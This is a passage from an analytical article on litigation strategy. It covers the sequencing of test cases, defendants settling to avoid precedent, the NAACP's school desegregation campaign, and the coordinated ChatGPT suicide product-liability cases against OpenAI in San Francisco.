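Unlike the litigator in the model, real litigators don't know exactly where the high court draws its line. Suppose the line in the first example is equally likely to be at 0.4 or 0.6. A claim at 0.5 then has an even chance of winning. A win leaves no error, but a loss moves the boundary to 0.7 and raises the error to 0.4, so the average error is 0.2, the same as doing nothing. A claim at 0.6 wins either way and leaves an error of only 0.05. Uncertainty is a strong reason to bring a safer case than the model's ideal one.

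The model also has no random outcomes, and its high court gives no reasons for its decisions. Real judges can write opinions that cover far more or far less than the facts in front of them. A litigator also can't simply put a case before the highest court, since the US Supreme Court agrees to hear only about one in a hundred of the cases brought to it. The researchers accept that such a simple model may reveal nothing about real courts. It is still useful for checking a plan, because a strategy that fails even when the litigator knows everything and has no rivals is unlikely to work in California.

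### Losing on purpose

Lawyers sometimes file cases they expect to lose, though seldom for the reason in the model. Some do so to reach a court that can change the law. In 2016 South Dakota passed a law requiring online retailers in other states to collect its sales tax, although a 1992 Supreme Court ruling forbade this. The state sued Wayfair and other retailers and conceded that the lower courts had to rule against it. They did, and in 2018 the Supreme Court overruled its 1992 decision.

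Another reason to bring a case is to show legislators that existing law gives victims no remedy. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at the tyre maker Goodyear, lost her equal pay claim at the Supreme Court in 2007 because she had filed it too late. Congress changed the deadline in January 2009. Ledbetter was trying to win, but her case shows how a loss can lead to a change in the law. The ruling was easy to explain, she was a sympathetic plaintiff, and Congress had the power to fix the problem.

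Litigators should consider the grounds on which each case is likely to fail. If a judge holds that a state's product liability statute covers only physical goods, legislators can amend the statute, but they can't undo a ruling that the First Amendment protects everything a chatbot writes by passing a law. A litigator who expects to lose should therefore leave out arguments that invite a constitutional ruling, even if they would slightly improve the chance of winning.

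The client also has to want this plan. South Dakota was suing on its own behalf and knew what the plan was, but a bereaved parent is entitled to a lawyer who is trying to win.

### How defendants avoid bad precedents

Defendants also choose which cases to fight. In 1974 the law professor Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* that a "repeat player", a party that is often in court, can "play for rules" by settling cases that might produce a bad precedent and fighting those likely to produce a good one. Someone who sues only once has no reason to care about the next case. OpenAI, with dozens of suits pending, is a repeat player in Galanter's sense.

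A company can have a strong incentive to settle a case before it sets a precedent. Suppose a family has a 35% chance of winning $20 million, so its claim is worth $7 million on average. A win would also set a precedent that costs the company $300 million in later cases, so the company's expected loss from a trial is 35% of $320 million, or $112 million. Any settlement between $7 million and $112 million leaves both sides better off, on average, than a trial. The people who would have benefited from the precedent have no part in the negotiation.

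Suppose the developer faces two claims, one at 0.35 and one at 0.5 on the line from 0 to 1. If the high court decides both, the boundary moves to 0.425. If the developer settles the claim at 0.5 and fights the one at 0.35, the boundary ends up at 0.625.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the two sides usually settle when the outcome is clear, so the disputes that reach trial are mostly close. If both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs should win about half of the trials. If the defendant has more at stake because of precedent, it settles more of its weak cases and wins more than half of the trials that remain. A run of trial victories for developers would therefore not show that most claims against them are weak.

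Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the settlement over Sewell Setzer's death came before the court reached the merits, which fits the pattern. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they settled to avoid a precedent. They may simply have wanted to avoid a trial about a child's death, but either way the case produced no ruling on the merits.

Dutz mentions a 2022 model by Hartline, Linna, Shan and Tang that is closer to real behaviour in this respect. Its plaintiffs compare the cost of litigation with what they expect to win, and settle if that pays better. They learn about the courts' rule only from cases that others have litigated, so each settlement leaves later plaintiffs with less information.

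Litigators who want a ruling can reduce this risk but not remove it:

- They can choose a nonprofit or a state as the plaintiff, since a nonprofit may want only an injunction and a state's settlements are usually public.
- They can ask for an early ruling on the main legal question, before the company has seen enough of the evidence to make a high offer.
- They can prepare several similar cases at once, so that the company has to settle all of them to avoid a decision.
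- After a win, they can refuse to join the company in asking an appeal court to wipe out the judgment. A California statute already restricts such agreements when they could harm the public or people outside the case.

None of this stops a client who decides to settle.

### When other plaintiffs file first

Other plaintiffs can upset a planned order of cases as easily as the defendant can. In the earlier example, the litigator won at 0.5 and moved the boundary to 0.3. If somebody else then takes a claim at 0.35 to the high court and loses, the boundary moves to 0.425. This can happen even when the other plaintiff shares the litigator's aims. Tamlyn Hunt, who represented himself in Hawaii, wanted much the same things as the nonprofits now suing in San Francisco, and every developer can cite the ruling against him.

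Rival law firms can sue over the same event. Edelson filed a state suit for the estate of Suzanne Adams, and about three weeks later Hagens Berman filed a federal suit for the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Judge Seeborg let both continue, partly because ChatGPT's role in the killing and its role in the suicide may be different questions. The firm with the weaker evidence may get the first ruling.

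The states have the same problem. After the eight attorneys general sued in October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts, including Florida's, that would consider many of the same claims at the same time. The first important ruling will come from whichever court moves fastest, and that court may not have the strongest case.

A rival's early case does not always do the harm that others fear. In 2009 the lawyers Theodore Olson and David Boies challenged California's ban on same-sex marriage in federal court, although the main gay-rights legal groups thought it too early to risk a Supreme Court ruling. The plaintiffs won at trial, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the ban's defenders had no standing to appeal. The trial ruling therefore stood in California but set no precedent for couples elsewhere.

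A litigant worried about a rival's case can offer the rival experts and documents, file an amicus brief making an argument the rival left out, or ask a court to put the cases before one judge. They can also file their own case sooner, but a rushed complaint may create the bad precedent they were trying to prevent.

### The NAACP's school cases

The best-known example of a planned order of cases is the campaign against segregated schools by the NAACP, the leading American civil-rights organisation of the time. *Plessy* let states separate the races if the facilities were equal. In 1935 Charles Hamilton Houston took charge of the campaign and began with law schools. Judges understood what a law school was for, and most Southern states had none for Black students, so no judge could call the facilities equal. Because the plaintiffs were few and adult, these cases also alarmed white voters less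 than mixing young children would have done.

In 1936 Maryland's highest court ordered the state's law school to admit Donald Murray, but the ruling bound only Maryland. In *Gaines* (1938), the US Supreme Court held that Missouri could not meet its duty to provide equal education by paying Black students to study law in other states. The plaintiff, Lloyd Gaines, disappeared in 1939 before he could enrol, and his case lapsed. The precedent still stood, but a campaign that depends on one plaintiff can stop suddenly.

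In *Sweatt* (1950), the Supreme Court ordered the University of Texas to admit a Black student to its law school. Texas had created a separate school for him, and the Court found it unequal partly because it lacked qualities that nobody could measure, such as reputation and professional contacts. On the same day, the Court ruled that the University of Oklahoma could not make a Black graduate student sit apart from his classmates. After these rulings, it was hard to see how any separate school could be equal. Similarly, the high court in the model runs out of rules that fit all its decisions.

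The NAACP's lawyers, now led by Thurgood Marshall, then stopped asking for equal facilities and attacked segregation itself. Five cases about younger pupils reached the Supreme Court together. In the one from Topeka, Kansas, the trial judges had found the Black and white schools substantially equal. That finding would have defeated the case in 1938, but in 1954 it helped, because the Court could not avoid deciding whether segregation was lawful by ordering better buildings. The plaintiffs in Kansas and South Carolina could reach the Supreme Court only because they had lost at trial.

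The campaign was less orderly than this account suggests. The historian Mark Tushnet has shown that the lawyers often improvised, depended on who came forward, and spent years on other matters such as teachers' pay. The Virginia case began with a strike by high-school students that the NAACP had not organised.

AI litigators will find it easier to copy the order of the NAACP's school segregation cases than the conditions under which it brought them. The campaign took 18 years from Murray's win to *Brown*, while AI companies replace their models every few months. One organisation brought most of the important cases, but many firms, nonprofits and states are now suing OpenAI. The NAACP also got its rulings because Southern officials rarely wanted to settle by integrating a school, whereas an AI developer can usually avoid a ruling by paying to settle.

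### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Nobody controlled the order of the suits over ChatGPT and suicide. Adam Raine's parents sued first, on August 26, 2025. On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more cases, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Later that month they asked the California court system to put all eight before a single judge.

In the petition accompanying the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers seeking coordination argued that the cases concern the same defendants, the same product and even the same version, GPT-4o. They expected to question at least 20 company witnesses, 15 experts and 25 other people, and wanted to do so once for all the cases. They knew of dozens of other possible claimants. They also pointed out that a California appeal court had allowed coordination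 of about 600 suits over breast implants from different manufacturers, and that coordinated cases don't have to be tried together.

OpenAI and Altman supported the petition. The Raines and the bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate, both clients of Edelson, opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) also reports objections from a single plaintiffs' lawyer. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the others, so they had the most to lose by waiting.

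Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination, as proceeding number 5431, on February 3, 2026. By then lawyers had added four more suits, for a total of twelve. Murphy left out a thirteenth because he had no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice. He also paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, so nobody could file discovery motions or challenge the complaints before then. OpenAI had already filed a separate motion for a pause, which he no longer needed to decide.

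Coordinating cases settles some disputes between rival lawyers. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team of four lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member committee, and warned that he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1, the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, including one brought by the Habib family from Lebanon, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

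#### Why coordination raises the stakes

Schulman will have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and his answer will affect every family in the group. One appeals court will review his rulings, and if it publishes an opinion, every trial court in the state must follow it.

The formula shows when coordination is worth the risk. Suppose coordination doubles both W and L for the invented family, to 80 and 30. At a 0.35 chance of winning, the score rises from 9.25 to 13.5, but at a 0.2 chance it falls from 1 to −3. The scores with and without coordination are equal when the chance is about 0.27. A family with a strong claim on an uncertain legal question should therefore care a great deal about which case the judge uses to decide it. Sharing costs improves these figures a little but doesn't change the pattern.

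The same reasoning helps explain why OpenAI supports coordination. It can defend its main legal argument once, avoid the risk that one of several judges rules against it early, and gain time.

#### Test trials

Judges who manage large groups of cases usually hold a few test trials, called bellwether trials, to show both sides what the other cases are worth. A verdict in one doesn't normally bind the other plaintiffs, so losing a test trial does much less legal damage than losing on a question of law. A loss can still lower the company's settlement offers to them.

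No news report up to early December 2026 gave a date for a first trial in proceeding 5431, but the social media cases offer a rough guide. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl is managing nearly 3,000 coordinated suits, and the first reached a verdict in March 2026, more than three years after families began suing. At the same speed, the first ChatGPT verdict would come in about 2029. The ChatGPT cases could go faster because there are far fewer of them and one company holds most of the evidence.

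Judge Kuhl has set the next round for March 16, 2027, with three cases remaining from the first group that went through discovery, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*. All three must be ready for trial, and she has not promised to try only one. This makes it harder for a company to avoid a verdict by settling, because another case can replace the one it settles. Snap and TikTok both settled with the first Los Angeles plaintiff shortly before trial, leaving Meta and YouTube to face the jury.

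The order of courts mattered as well. The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts came before the first federal test trial, which the court had set for June 15, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The federal litigation covers thousands of claims, including claims by dozens of states, and both sides knew before trial what two juries had thought of similar evidence.

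The families suing OpenAI will want to start with a death that complete chat logs tie closely to ChatGPT. A plaintiff with only psychiatric injuries is a riskier choice. According to Mondaq, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims in December 2025 that the betting company DraftKings had designed its product to be addictive, because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. California law may differ, but OpenAI would raise the point.

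OpenAI will prefer to start with a user whose medical history or chat logs support its defence. Judges often let each side nominate some of the test cases, because a verdict in the strongest or weakest case is a poor guide to the others. OpenAI can still settle the cases the families nominate and go to trial on the ones it nominated. To prevent that, the families' lawyers need several strong cases ready for trial on the same day, and enough money to try them.
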